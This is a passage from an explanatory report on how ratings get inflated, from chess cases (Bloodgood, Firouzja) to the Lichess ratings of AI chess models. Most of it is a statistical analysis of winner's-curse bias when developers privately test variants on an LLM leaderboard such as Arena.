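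The point about rating deviations is arithmetically correct. An account with a deviation of 350 gains about 20 points for beating an established opponent rated 600 points lower, while an account with a deviation of 50 gains only about half a point. Only games against stronger opponents would have shown whether Eduard's bots had climbed above their true strength.

The leaderboard team has since made its bans private. That spares operators a public accusation, but outsiders can no longer see how the team applies a rule with no stated threshold.

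### Claude Bloodgood's prison rating

Officials in over-the-board chess have had to decide similar cases, with places in major championships at stake. Claude Bloodgood, who was serving a life sentence in Virginia for murdering his mother, organised rated chess inside the prison. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* gives his rating in the US Chess Federation's annual lists as 1873 in 1978 and 2386 when he reappeared in 1993, although the federation's records showed no games in between. The prison resumed rated tournaments in early 1994, and over the next five years he played 3,174 games in 699 of them, or nearly two games a day.

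By 1996 his rating was 2712, which made him eligible for an invitation to the US Championship. Borger (1999), in *Endgame*, reports that the federation ranked him second in the country that year. Some of the prison's tournaments admitted visitors, and Virginia players who had met him told Grinberg that he played more like someone rated 1700.

The federation investigated and did not invite him. Grinberg thinks Bloodgood, once the rating statistician of the Virginia Chess Federation, probably manipulated the system to raise his own rating and those of several fellow inmates. Bloodgood denied doing anything wrong and blamed the way the federation ran its ratings. Prisoners mostly had only each other to play, and ratings in a closed group can drift without arranged results, so his rating alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone lost on purpose.

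The federation was already dealing with another source of unearned points. It gave players a rating floor, a level below which their rating could not fall. When a player at the floor lost, the winner gained points but the loser's rating stayed the same. In February 1996 the board of the US Chess Federation (1996) noted a growing number of matches and "private" tournaments that used such players to raise the ratings of particular people. As a stopgap, it ruled that nobody could gain points from a player at the floor in a match or in a tournament where everyone plays everyone.

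The federation's delegates withdrew that rule in August and lowered the floors by 100 points instead. They also excluded prison members' ratings from "Top 50" lists and invitations, according to *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (Lieberman, 1996). The board then allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating if the ratings committee recommended it.

The US Chess Federation's *Advance Agenda for the 1996 USCF Board of Delegates Meeting* (1996) contains another proposal from that committee. When a prison member became a regular member, the federation would treat the old rating as if it were based on a single game, so that results against outsiders would quickly replace it. The measures applied to all prison members and did not name Bloodgood. His rating was still 2639 when he died in 2001, but under the new rule it could no longer qualify him for an invitation.

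### Alireza Firouzja's matches in Chartres

One place in the 2024 Candidates Tournament was reserved for the highest-rated player on FIDE's January list who had not already qualified. In December 2023, Alireza Firouzja, rated 2750, was just behind Wesley So. The Week in Chess (2023), a chess news site, reported that Firouzja would play two games against each of three grandmasters in Chartres, France, between 18 and 22 December. His opponents' average rating was 2497.

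On the first day, FIDE (2023) responded to concerns that the organisers had arranged the event to help Firouzja qualify. It said that its regulations allowed it to leave any tournament unrated, that it would examine the organisation and all the games before deciding, and that it would discuss changes to the rules. Two days later, the US Chess Federation, So's national body, wrote to FIDE's president to demand that the games not count. ChessBase (2023) noted that the organisers had not broken any existing FIDE rule.

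The opponents were too strong for the 400-point rule to apply. At a gap of 253 points, the formula predicts a score of 81%, or about 4.9 out of 6. A perfect score would therefore have gained Firouzja about 11 points at K = 10. He won five games and drew the last against Sergey Fedorchuk. Colodro (2023) reported in *Firouzja held to a draw by Fedorchuk* that Firouzja lost 2.8 rating points from the draw and fell behind Wesley So again.

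If all the ratings were accurate, the choice of opponents gave Firouzja no advantage on average. His advantage was that he knew how many points he needed and could add games until he had them or the year ended.

The following week, Firouzja withdrew from the World Rapid and Blitz Championships and entered an open tournament in Rouen, where he won all seven games. ChessBase recorded that he gained 0.8 rating points for beating a player rated 1686. He gained nothing for beating one rated 1858, because FIDE then let a player benefit from the 400-point rule only once per tournament. According to *Firouzja Overtakes Wesley So To Grab Candidates Rating Spot*, the seven wins put him ahead of So even without the games in Chartres.

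FIDE left Chartres out of its January rating list. The Week in Chess' *15th Rouen Open 2023* (2023) reports that the list counted only Firouzja's results from Rouen and an earlier event, the Sinquefield Cup, and put him a couple of points ahead of So. Firouzja had picked both December events, Chartres and Rouen, for the same purpose, and some of his opponents in Rouen were far weaker than those in Chartres. But Rouen was open to other players, and its pairing system decided whom he met.

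FIDE's *Policy on Ratings and Titles* describes ratings as a statistically meaningful measure based on competitive events, and says titles should come from events where all players have the same conditions and are trying for the best result. Neither principle forbids players to choose their opponents or to enter an event for the sake of their rating. The Week in Chess pointed out that Ding Liren had qualified for the previous Candidates Tournament by a similar method. Its writer had sympathised with Ding, who needed games after a break forced by the pandemic, but now thought FIDE should stop awarding a place by rating.

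## Chess ratings earned against one group and quoted for another

### The DeepMind network's two ratings

In work first posted in February 2024, Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a neural network could imitate a chess engine without search, the exploration of possible future moves that engines rely on. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those estimates. In a game, the network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

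The network earned two ratings on Lichess in blitz, a format that gives each player a few minutes for the game. One rating, 2299, came from 228 games in which its account accepted both people and bots. People made up less than 4.5% of those games because people on Lichess rarely play bots, and the paper lists the rating as "vs. Bots". The other rating, 2895, came from 174 games against people, when the account declined all bots.

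The abstract gives the network's 2895 rating, states that it is against humans and calls it grandmaster level, but leaves out the network's other rating, 2299. The grandmaster label is fair for games against people, because the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). Each of the network's ratings is based on about 200 games, so luck can explain only a small part of the 596-point difference.

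### The network's place among engines

Ruoss and colleagues also rated several engines on Lichess and ran their own tournament, in which each pair of programs played 400 games. "Leela" in the table is Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network.

| Program | Rating in the tournament | Lichess rating against bots | Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network | 2299 | 2299 | 228 |
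| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 2224 | 37 |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 2620 | 44 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 30 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 2940 | 42 |

The network learned from the version of Stockfish that spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move. Entering 2895 as the network's rating in the Lichess column would place it well above that version and just below the stronger one. The Elo formula would then predict that the network scores 74% against the version it learned from and 44% against the stronger one. In the tournament, the network finished 412 Elo points below the first and 636 below the second, which correspond to scores of about 9% and 2.5%. The Stockfish ratings in the Lichess column come from games against bots, so they are comparable only with the network's Lichess rating against bots, 2299.

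The two columns are partly dependent because Ruoss and colleagues set the tournament scale by fixing the network at its Lichess rating of 2299. Only the gaps between programs can be used to check one column against the other. Those gaps agree closely for Stockfish, but Leela with search came out 238 points higher in the tournament than on Lichess, where a rating from 30 or 40 games is a rough estimate.

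### Why people and bots produced different ratings

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that resignations may have helped the network against people. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so when several moves look certain to win, it can switch between plans and fail to win. People often resign before that happens, but bots keep playing.

Resignations probably can't explain the whole difference. A program with an accurate rating of 2299 scores about 50% against bots with the same rating, and it would need to score 97% against them to perform at 2895. For resignations to explain that gap, nearly every game it failed to win would have to include a position that a human opponent would have resigned. But strong players who examined the games traced most of the network's losses against bots to a single tactical blunder in each game. The operators had also added a safeguard that played Stockfish's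 choice among the network's top five moves if the network gave all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

The two scales may also have drifted apart, as ratings can when groups rarely play each other. In that case, a player of the same strength could be rated 2299 among bots and 2895 among people.

Another possible explanation is that people and bots punish different mistakes. The strong players described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that set difficult problems but were not always sound. In one game, it sacrificed a piece incorrectly, but its human opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. If bots refute such moves and people usually don't, the network really is stronger against people than other programs with the same rating against bots.

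One program's two ratings cannot show how much each explanation contributes, and Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network against people because the games took too long. A better experiment would rate several programs under both policies. Suppose another engine, also rated 2299 against bots, then played only people. If drift between the two rating scales explained the whole gap, the engine should also reach about 2895. If it reached only 2500, drift would account for roughly 200 points, and the rest would come from something particular to the network. The experiment would need engines with different styles, because any one engine might have its own advantage against people.

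Researchers could also use game records to count how often people and bots exploited the network's blunders, and have an engine play on from positions where people resigned to see how often the network failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues did not pursue the question, which they considered "not central" to a paper about imitating search.

The same network has since received a third rating. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested it against Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 10 and estimated its rating at 2682. That is 383 points above its Lichess rating against bots, although the opponents were programs in both cases. The rating therefore depends on more than whether the opponents are people or programs.

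### Calibration against Stockfish's skill levels

Many researchers avoid chess servers and play their model against Stockfish at several of its 21 skill levels. Each level has an approximate published rating, so the researchers can calculate the model's rating from its results. The method is inexpensive and no opponent can refuse a game, but the calculated rating depends on the ratings assigned to the levels.

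Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, rate Stockfish level 0 at about 1320, level 1 at 1468 and level 5 at 2204. They warn that these ratings change with the hardware, the Stockfish version, the time control and the memory available for storing positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cite 1350 to 1440 for level 0. They could not reproduce the Stockfish used to train the DeepMind network, because its strength at 50 milliseconds per move depends heavily on the chip.

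Limiting how many positions Stockfish examines, rather than how long it runs, removes the effect of processor speed and makes a test easier to repeat. Frisoni and colleagues allowed 100,000 positions per move. However, a rating calibrated under other conditions may not describe Stockfish under this limit.

Stockfish's lower levels also make unusual mistakes. The engine weakens itself by sometimes choosing an inferior move at random, more often at lower levels, rather than by looking less far ahead. A model that does well against these mistakes may not do as well against a club player or a simpler engine with the same nominal rating.

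A chess model's rating can also depend on which colour it plays. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimated the rating of an earlier model by Karvonen at 2000 when it played only White, and at 1301 overall. A strong engine had always played White in the model's training games, so the model had learned to play White much better than Black.

These differences make ratings from separate papers hard to compare. Frisoni and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. Frisoni and colleagues ask readers to treat the ratings from their own tournament as comparisons within it, not as estimates that would hold online.

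### Later research bots on Lichess

Mészáros and colleagues trained a network the same size as DeepMind's and put it on Lichess, where it played people and bots. They reported which opponents it faced in standard chess and two variants. The variants were Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and Horde, which gives White 36 pawns and no other pieces.

| Game | Rating | Games | Share of games against people | Opponents' average rating | Network's score |
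|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bullet | 1550 | 100 | 14% | 1572 | 44.5% |
| Standard, blitz | 1493 | 55 | 13% | 1544 | 52.5% |
| Chess960 | 1571 | 100 | 57% | 2041 | 30% |
| Horde | 1178 | 50 | 76% | 1650 | 30% |

Lichess rates bullet and blitz games separately. The network's blitz rating was 57 points lower than its bullet rating, but it put the network ahead of 51% of the site's players, compared with 48.5% for the bullet rating.

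Mészáros and colleagues concluded from the ratings of 1550 and 1571 that the network plays Chess960 almost as well as standard chess against Lichess users. But it faced mostly bots in standard chess and mostly people in Chess960. Against a fixed set of five Stockfish levels, it finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. They suggest that Chess960 weakens people's play more than Stockfish's because people rely on memorised openings. That may be right, but the change of rating pool could also have hidden a real drop in the network's play. They acknowledge that they could not control who played the network and that this may have biased the ratings.

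The table also shows that the opponents' average rating can be misleading. A player who scores 30% against opponents all rated 2041 performs at about 1894, far above the network's Chess960 rating of 1571. A wide spread of opponents could explain the difference. If half were rated near 2600 and half near 1480, a player rated 1571 would lose almost every game to the first group and score about 63% against the second, for 31% overall.

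Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, made 16 bots from one Leela network. One bot used the complete network, and the others played the moves the network would have chosen at earlier stages of its computation. All 16 played only other bots. On 28 October 2026, Lichess rated the complete network at 2306 in bullet, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid, each with an uncertainty of 45 points, based on 959 games in total.

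Sandmann and colleagues note that Lichess has few weak bots, so their own weakest bots played the same opponents repeatedly. The bots also varied their moves only in the opening, which led to repetitive games. A repeated game adds little new information, so 45 points is probably too low an estimate of the uncertainty.

They also ran a tournament among the 16 versions, which ranked them in much the same order as Lichess did but spaced them differently. The gap between the weakest and the strongest was 1917 points in the tournament and 1489 in Lichess bullet. To set the tournament scale, they gave another Leela network the 2292 rating it had earned in DeepMind's tournament. That rating depended on the DeepMind network's 2299, which was based on 228 games, so any error in the 2299 carried over into a different group's results.

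### Language models and the grandmaster label

*ChessQA* (2025) describes rating general-purpose language models at chess through matches against calibrated engine levels or through leaderboards such as Kaggle's Game Arena, where models play one another. *LLM CHESS* (2025) used the engine Dragon 1, whose levels have estimated Chess.com ratings. Of the models it tested, only OpenAI's o3, on a low reasoning setting, rated above the average Chess.com user's 611.

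*LLM CHESS* also gives 2839 as the site's top rating and attributes it to Magnus Carlsen. Mészáros and colleagues give 2839 as Carlsen's rating in classical over-the-board chess in September 2025. The average and maximum ratings that *LLM CHESS* uses for comparison therefore probably come from different rating pools.

Language models sometimes attempt illegal moves, so the rules for handling those moves also affect ratings. Game Arena allows up to three retries, while Frisoni and colleagues counted a single illegal move as a loss. When they restricted their main model to legal moves, its score against Stockfish's lowest level rose from 69.7% to 78.1%, a gain of about 75 rating points.

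Language models had improved greatly by October 2026, when Bhaskar and colleagues rated Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071. They rated their own model, QUEEN, at 2697 and said it played at the level of a typical grandmaster. QUEEN connects a small language model to a Leela network and explains its moves in words.

Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines that Bhaskar and colleagues had chosen. The engines' ratings ran from 1978 to 2865 and averaged 2439. The games began from two set openings, and each model played both colours. The researchers wanted to run more, but a game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost over $15.

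If none of the games were drawn, QUEEN's rating would have a standard error of about 83 points and a 95% range of roughly 2535 to 2860. Draws would narrow the range somewhat. That range includes the median Lichess blitz ratings of both grandmasters (2730) and International Masters (2560), the next title down. Twelve of the 32 games were against engines rated about 2000. A player rated 2697 should beat those engines almost every time, so these games supply only about 6% of the information about QUEEN's rating, though they were more useful for rating the weaker models. QUEEN's lead of more than 600 points over GPT-5.6-Sol is far too large to be luck.

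QUEEN played no people, so more games against the same engines would not settle the grandmaster claim. Bhaskar and colleagues used the known strength of Leela networks to place the engines' ratings on the Lichess scale, but the DeepMind case shows that a program's results against engines may not predict its results against people. QUEEN had also trained on positions from its own games against Stockfish, at a range of strengths that covered three of the eight test opponents, and this training may have helped it in the test. A few hundred rated games against people would test the claim directly.

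The grandmaster comparison also depends on which pool the grandmasters' ratings come from. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* rates its model at 2630 and places it above about 90% of grandmasters. On the Lichess blitz scale, even 2697 is below the median grandmaster. The 90% figure probably relies on grandmasters' over-the-board ratings, which form a separate pool from Lichess ratings.

### What a rating claim must state

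A reader needs the following to interpret a chess rating:

- The rating pool. This means the server or tournament, the time control, and the shares of people and bots. If the opponents are engines, it also means their version, settings and hardware.
- The opponents' average rating, and preferably the spread. Lopsided games reveal little about the stronger player. If no games are drawn, a rating from 174 games has a standard error of about 26 points against equal opponents, 46 against opponents 400 points weaker and 116 against opponents 750 points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues do not give this average for their human opponents. One whose game they analyse had a rating of 2145, or 750 points below the network's.
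- The number of games, including how many repeated the same moves or the same matchup.
- Who could refuse a game. The DeepMind team turned away bots, but people also decided whether to play. Frisoni and colleagues point out that those willing to challenge an unknown bot may not be typical of the site's players.

DeepMind's result is a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, earned in 174 games against people who chose to play a bot. DeepMind refused all games against other bots and did not report the opponents' average rating.

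## Why the best of several private variants scores too high

A developer who tests private variants on Arena, unlike the operator of a chess bot, can leave out the lower scores and release only the variant that scored highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate that variant's true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

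### The best of N equal variants

Suppose a developer enters two identical variants. Each observed score is the true score plus some luck, and the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The gap between the two scores then averages 2s/√π, or 1.13s. The higher score lies half a gap above the midpoint, and the midpoint is correct on average, so the higher score exceeds the truth by an average of

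s/√π ≈ 0.56s

With N variants, the highest score falls below some value x only if all N scores do. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability for the highest is F(x) multiplied by itself N times. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that

average highest score − average single score = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)ᴺ] dx

Because F(x) lies between 0 and 1, raising it to the power N makes it smaller. The integral is therefore positive for any distribution in which scores vary. For a normal distribution, the integral gives an excess of 1.54s for 10 variants, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50.

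The size of s depends on the number of votes. Between two equally strong models, a decisive vote (one that isn't a tie) is a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After n votes, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one rating point changes the expected share by 0.00144, so in rating points

s = 0.5 / (0.00144 × √n) ≈ 347/√n

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, if the opponents' scores are accurate.

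| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score | At 1,000 votes each | At 3,000 votes each | How often a 95% interval around the best score misses the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 points | 4 points | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 points | 10 points | 22% |
| 27 | 2.0s | 22 points | 13 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 points | 14 points | 72% |

The third row matches the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues found Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. The last column shows why a confidence interval offers little protection. An ordinary interval accounts for chance variation in one score, but not for the developer choosing that score because it was high.

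Each extra variant raises the excess by less than the one before. Going from 50 variants to 100 adds only 0.26s, or less than two points at 3,000 votes per variant. The excess grows more when a fixed number of votes is split among more variants, because each score also becomes noisier. With 30,000 votes in all, the best of 10 identical variants scores about 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 32.

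### From points to places

A few extra points can raise a model's rank because Arena's leading models have very similar scores. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. A score that was 14 points too high would therefore raise a model four or five places.

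Hays and colleagues at MIT studied developers who publicly enter identical copies of a model and care only about their best rank. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers with equally good models enter one copy each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 53%. An extra copy can also hurt its owner, because a new competitor slightly changes everyone's fitted scores. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs this harm for any model that has a real but uncertain prospect of coming first.

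They also ran simulations that treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The models that gained had scores close to those of several rivals, and gains were larger in categories such as coding, which had 30 or fewer votes per pair of models. The simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so these gains came from luck alone and not from a fault in the scoring formula. Every copy stayed on the leaderboard in the simulations, whereas private testing hides the lower scores. In both cases, the developer benefits from the luckiest score.

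### The winner's curse on fixed benchmarks

The same effect occurs on benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck raised the top score on 14 such benchmarks. The estimates ran from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. Halving the amount added by luck takes about four times as many tasks.

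On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

As a check, each benchmark was split in half at random, and the leader on one half was scored again on the other. Over many splits, the leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. Luck affects scores more on half a benchmark than on a whole one, so this gap is larger than the excess in the published scores.

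The 0.9 points may seem small, given that a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. One reason is that few of the 173 systems were close to the top. Another is that all the systems attempted the same tasks, so an easy set would raise every score without helping any one system win. On Arena, each variant is tested with different prompts, voters and opponents, so less of the luck is shared. Xu and colleagues compared only systems on public leaderboards, and warn that selective reporting can add further bias. Selective disclosure, in which a developer sees its results before choosing which to publish, would have this effect if the leaders were each the best of several attempts and the others were never published.

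### Two simulations of private testing

Singh and colleagues and Arena's organisers each simulated best-of-N selection on Arena, and their results differ roughly tenfold.

In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of up to 50 variants from a normal distribution centred on 1200. They kept the highest score and averaged it over 100 runs for each number of variants. The paper's main text reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix about the same graph reports 50 points from 20. The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes the graph as showing a 100-point gain from 20 variants.

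These figures can't all come from the same settings. The best of ten variants lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. With 20 variants, a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27, and a gain of 100 requires about 54. Chance could shift an average of 100 runs by only a few points, which is too little to explain these differences.

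Arena's organisers objected that the result was "entirely driven" by the spread Singh and colleagues had assumed. They are right, because a larger assumed spread produces a proportionally larger gain. The organisers instead simulated identical variants, starting from real Arena data and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the simulated votes. In its public reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

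In their appendix, Singh and colleagues also consider identical variants and work through an example with a true spread of 20 points. The table compares the published figures with the calculations above.

| Source | Variants | True spread | Published gain | Calculated here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 | Not stated | About 100 points | Requires a spread of 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 | Not stated | 50 points | Requires a spread of 27 |
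| Singh and colleagues, example with 3,000 votes | 50 | 20 points | About 56 points | 47 points |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants with 3,000 votes | 50 | None | 17.7 points | 14 points |
| Arena, identical variants with 3,000 votes | 50 | None | About 11 points | 14 points |

For identical variants, Singh and colleagues' figure and Arena's differ by only about seven points. Singh and colleagues' figure is too high because they approximate the excess as s√(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N. For 50 variants, this gives 2.80s instead of the exact 2.25s, and for two variants it gives roughly double the exact value. Ties may explain why Arena's figure is lower than 14 points. If a third of the votes were ties and each counted as half a win, scores would vary less and the gain would be about 12 points.

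The results differ so much because the simulations measure different things. Arena's variants were identical, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. Singh and colleagues drew true scores and simulated no votes for their graph, so the gain it shows is the real difference between the best variant and the average one. The best variant would keep that score however many people voted.

Neither simulation shows how much developers' variants differ. In Singh and colleagues' live test, two versions of one Cohere model scored 38 points apart. That gap would be ordinary if the spread, including luck, were around 30 points, but a single pair is weak evidence. A spread of 65 seems too large for candidates from the same developer, because it would put the best and worst of ten about 200 points apart, more than three times the gap that Hays and colleagues report between first and 20th place. Singh and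 colleagues also describe final candidates as within similar overall performance bands. Only Arena and the developers have the private scores needed to measure the actual spread.

### Separating luck from real differences

When variants differ, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Let σ be the spread of the true scores. Observed scores have a spread of √(σ² + s²), because differences in quality and luck both contribute. If m is the multiple for N variants from the earlier table (1.54 for ten, for example), the best observed score lies on average

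m × √(σ² + s²)

above the developer's average variant. A share σ²/(σ² + s²) of this is real, and the remaining s²/(σ² + s²) is luck. For 20 variants, m is 1.87. With 3,000 votes each, the results are:

| True spread between variants | Lead of the best score over the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 0 | 12 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 6 | 9 |
| 10 points | 22 points | 16 | 6 |
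| 25 points | 48 points | 45 | 3 |

Luck inflates the best score less when the variants differ more in quality, because a much better variant will usually come first without it. Arena chose identical variants, which gives the largest overestimate that luck can produce for a given number of variants and votes. This is the least favourable assumption about luck for Arena, but it leaves out real differences between the variants.

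With fewer votes, luck accounts for more of the winner's lead. If the spread is still 25 points but each variant gets only 1,000 votes, the best of 20 leads the average by 51 points, of which 43 are real and eight are luck. The published score is higher than with 3,000 votes, even though the developer has on average picked a slightly worse model.

### What fresh votes remove

Arena argues that it keeps collecting votes from new users, so the bias "quickly goes to zero". How quickly depends on whether the votes used for choosing the variant still count. If a model keeps n votes from private testing and gains f fresh ones, the part due to luck shrinks to

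n / (n + f)

of its original size. Take the best of 50 identical variants, 14 points too high after 3,000 votes each. Another 3,000 votes would halve the excess to seven points, but reducing it to one point would take about 40,000.

Arena said in its reply that it used to publish a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model could therefore join the leaderboard with a score based entirely on the votes its developer had used to choose it. For the best of 27 identical variants, that score would have been about 16 points too high. Arena said it would now mark some scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This reduces the excess but does not remove it if the old votes still count.

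Hays and colleagues point out that if the public score uses only votes cast after release, a developer gains nothing from a lucky private test. Private testing could still help developers identify their best model.

Fresh votes do not reduce the real part of the lead. In the example with a 25-point spread, they would eventually remove three of the 48 points, but the other 45 would remain even after a million votes.

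### Whether a real gain counts as bias

Singh and colleagues compare the released model with the developer's average variant. They call its whole lead bias, and write that this bias would remain even with unlimited votes if the variants differ. The abstract of their paper in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, still states that choosing the best score biases Arena scores. The organisers apply the word "bias" only to the part of the lead due to luck, because they compare the released model with its own true score.

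The organisers' baseline is the right one for someone choosing between released models, because they will use the variant that the developer released, not the average of those it tested. On that baseline, the score in the example is three points too high, not 48. *Feedback on Figure 7* states that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", and Arena added in its reply that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. According to The Decoder, Arena also wrote that if private testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence holds only if the developer releases the variant it tested, which Meta did not do with Llama 4.

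The wider baseline matters to anyone who uses the leaderboard to compare developers. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models whose developer tested many variants and a stronger family whose developer could enter only one, and the weaker family finished higher. Suppose the stronger developer's variants are 20 points better on average, with a true spread of 25 points in both families and 3,000 votes for each variant. If each developer enters one variant at random, the weaker developer ranks higher 29% of the time. If the weaker developer can pick the best of 20 while the stronger still enters one at random, that rises to 83%. Nearly all of this advantage is real, in that voters do prefer the weaker developer's released model, but the ranking no longer shows which developer generally builds better models.

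A rival with one entry would use its own tests to choose it. Picking the best of 20 variants on an internal test would also raise the expected Arena score, by about 23 points if the internal results had a correlation of 0.5 with true Arena scores. In this example, that would cut the weaker developer's average lead from 28 points to five. Unequal access to Arena is therefore less unfair when developers can predict its voters' preferences well without it.

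Even with equal access, a gain on Arena may not carry over to other work. The variant that wins the best-of-20 test is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than the other variants, as judged by Arena's voters. If the correlation between Arena scores and performance at legal research is 0.5 across the variants, the winner is only 0.9 standard deviations better at legal research. Choosing by Arena score is no better than choosing at random if the correlation is zero, and worse if it is negative.

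In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three different mixtures of data. They measured how often each version beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
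|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on ArenaHard is equivalent to about 200 Elo points, but the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent the Arena leaderboard because it is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. But a close match across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

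MMLU is also a weak test of whether the improvement carries over. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge before fine-tuning, so even a broadly useful fine-tuning mixture might leave its MMLU score unchanged. The experiment also changed the training data, whereas best-of-N selection chooses among finished models. A closer test would score all of a developer's variants on Arena and on tasks its customers do, then check whether the Arena winner does best on those tasks.

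## Private testing on Arena and the rules that followed

Outsiders could not tell from Arena's released data whether developers were using best-of-N selection, because Arena leaves out battles involving private variants (a battle is one comparison between two anonymous answers). Singh and colleagues had to use the site themselves to find the variants.

### How the audit counted private variants

"The Leaderboard Illusion" covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using data from about 2 million battles. Most of the battles came from Arena's public releases. Arena also gave Cohere the records of 43,729 battles involving Cohere's own models. The scores, vote counts and licences came from old copies of the leaderboard.

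To find private variants, Singh and colleagues ran a script on Arena from January to March 2025 that opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked both models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. In March, they also ran about 500 battles on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

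| Developer | Private variants on the main leaderboard | Further variants on the vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun and xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Academic labs | 0 | 0 |

These counts depend on the models' answers about themselves. One Meta variant, labelled "kronus", named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, but seven of the 27, labelled "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", did so only one to four times each. Models can also name the wrong developer. Six experimental systems belonging to Arena answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them. Singh and colleagues could not assign another 14 variants to any developer.

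The script also missed some variants. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, while the audit lists six, although Arena's count covers about one more month. Meta stood out because the three months ended just before it released Llama 4. Developers with no launch due that spring may have tested as many variants at other times.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began earlier. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several models at once, because no developer trains a new model in a week. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since two versions already in development could have finished a week apart.

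Cohere's models had been on the leaderboard since March 2024, and its researchers first contacted Arena that November because one model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in too few battles. They then learned from Arena that some developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere's own private variants in the table were part of the researchers' experiments. As a competitor, Cohere had reasons to find fault, but Singh and colleagues published the label of every variant with examples of its answers, and Arena did not mention the count of 27 when it listed errors in the paper. According to a news report that Nexa reposted, Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, "like we have helped many other model providers".

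### Whether every developer could test privately

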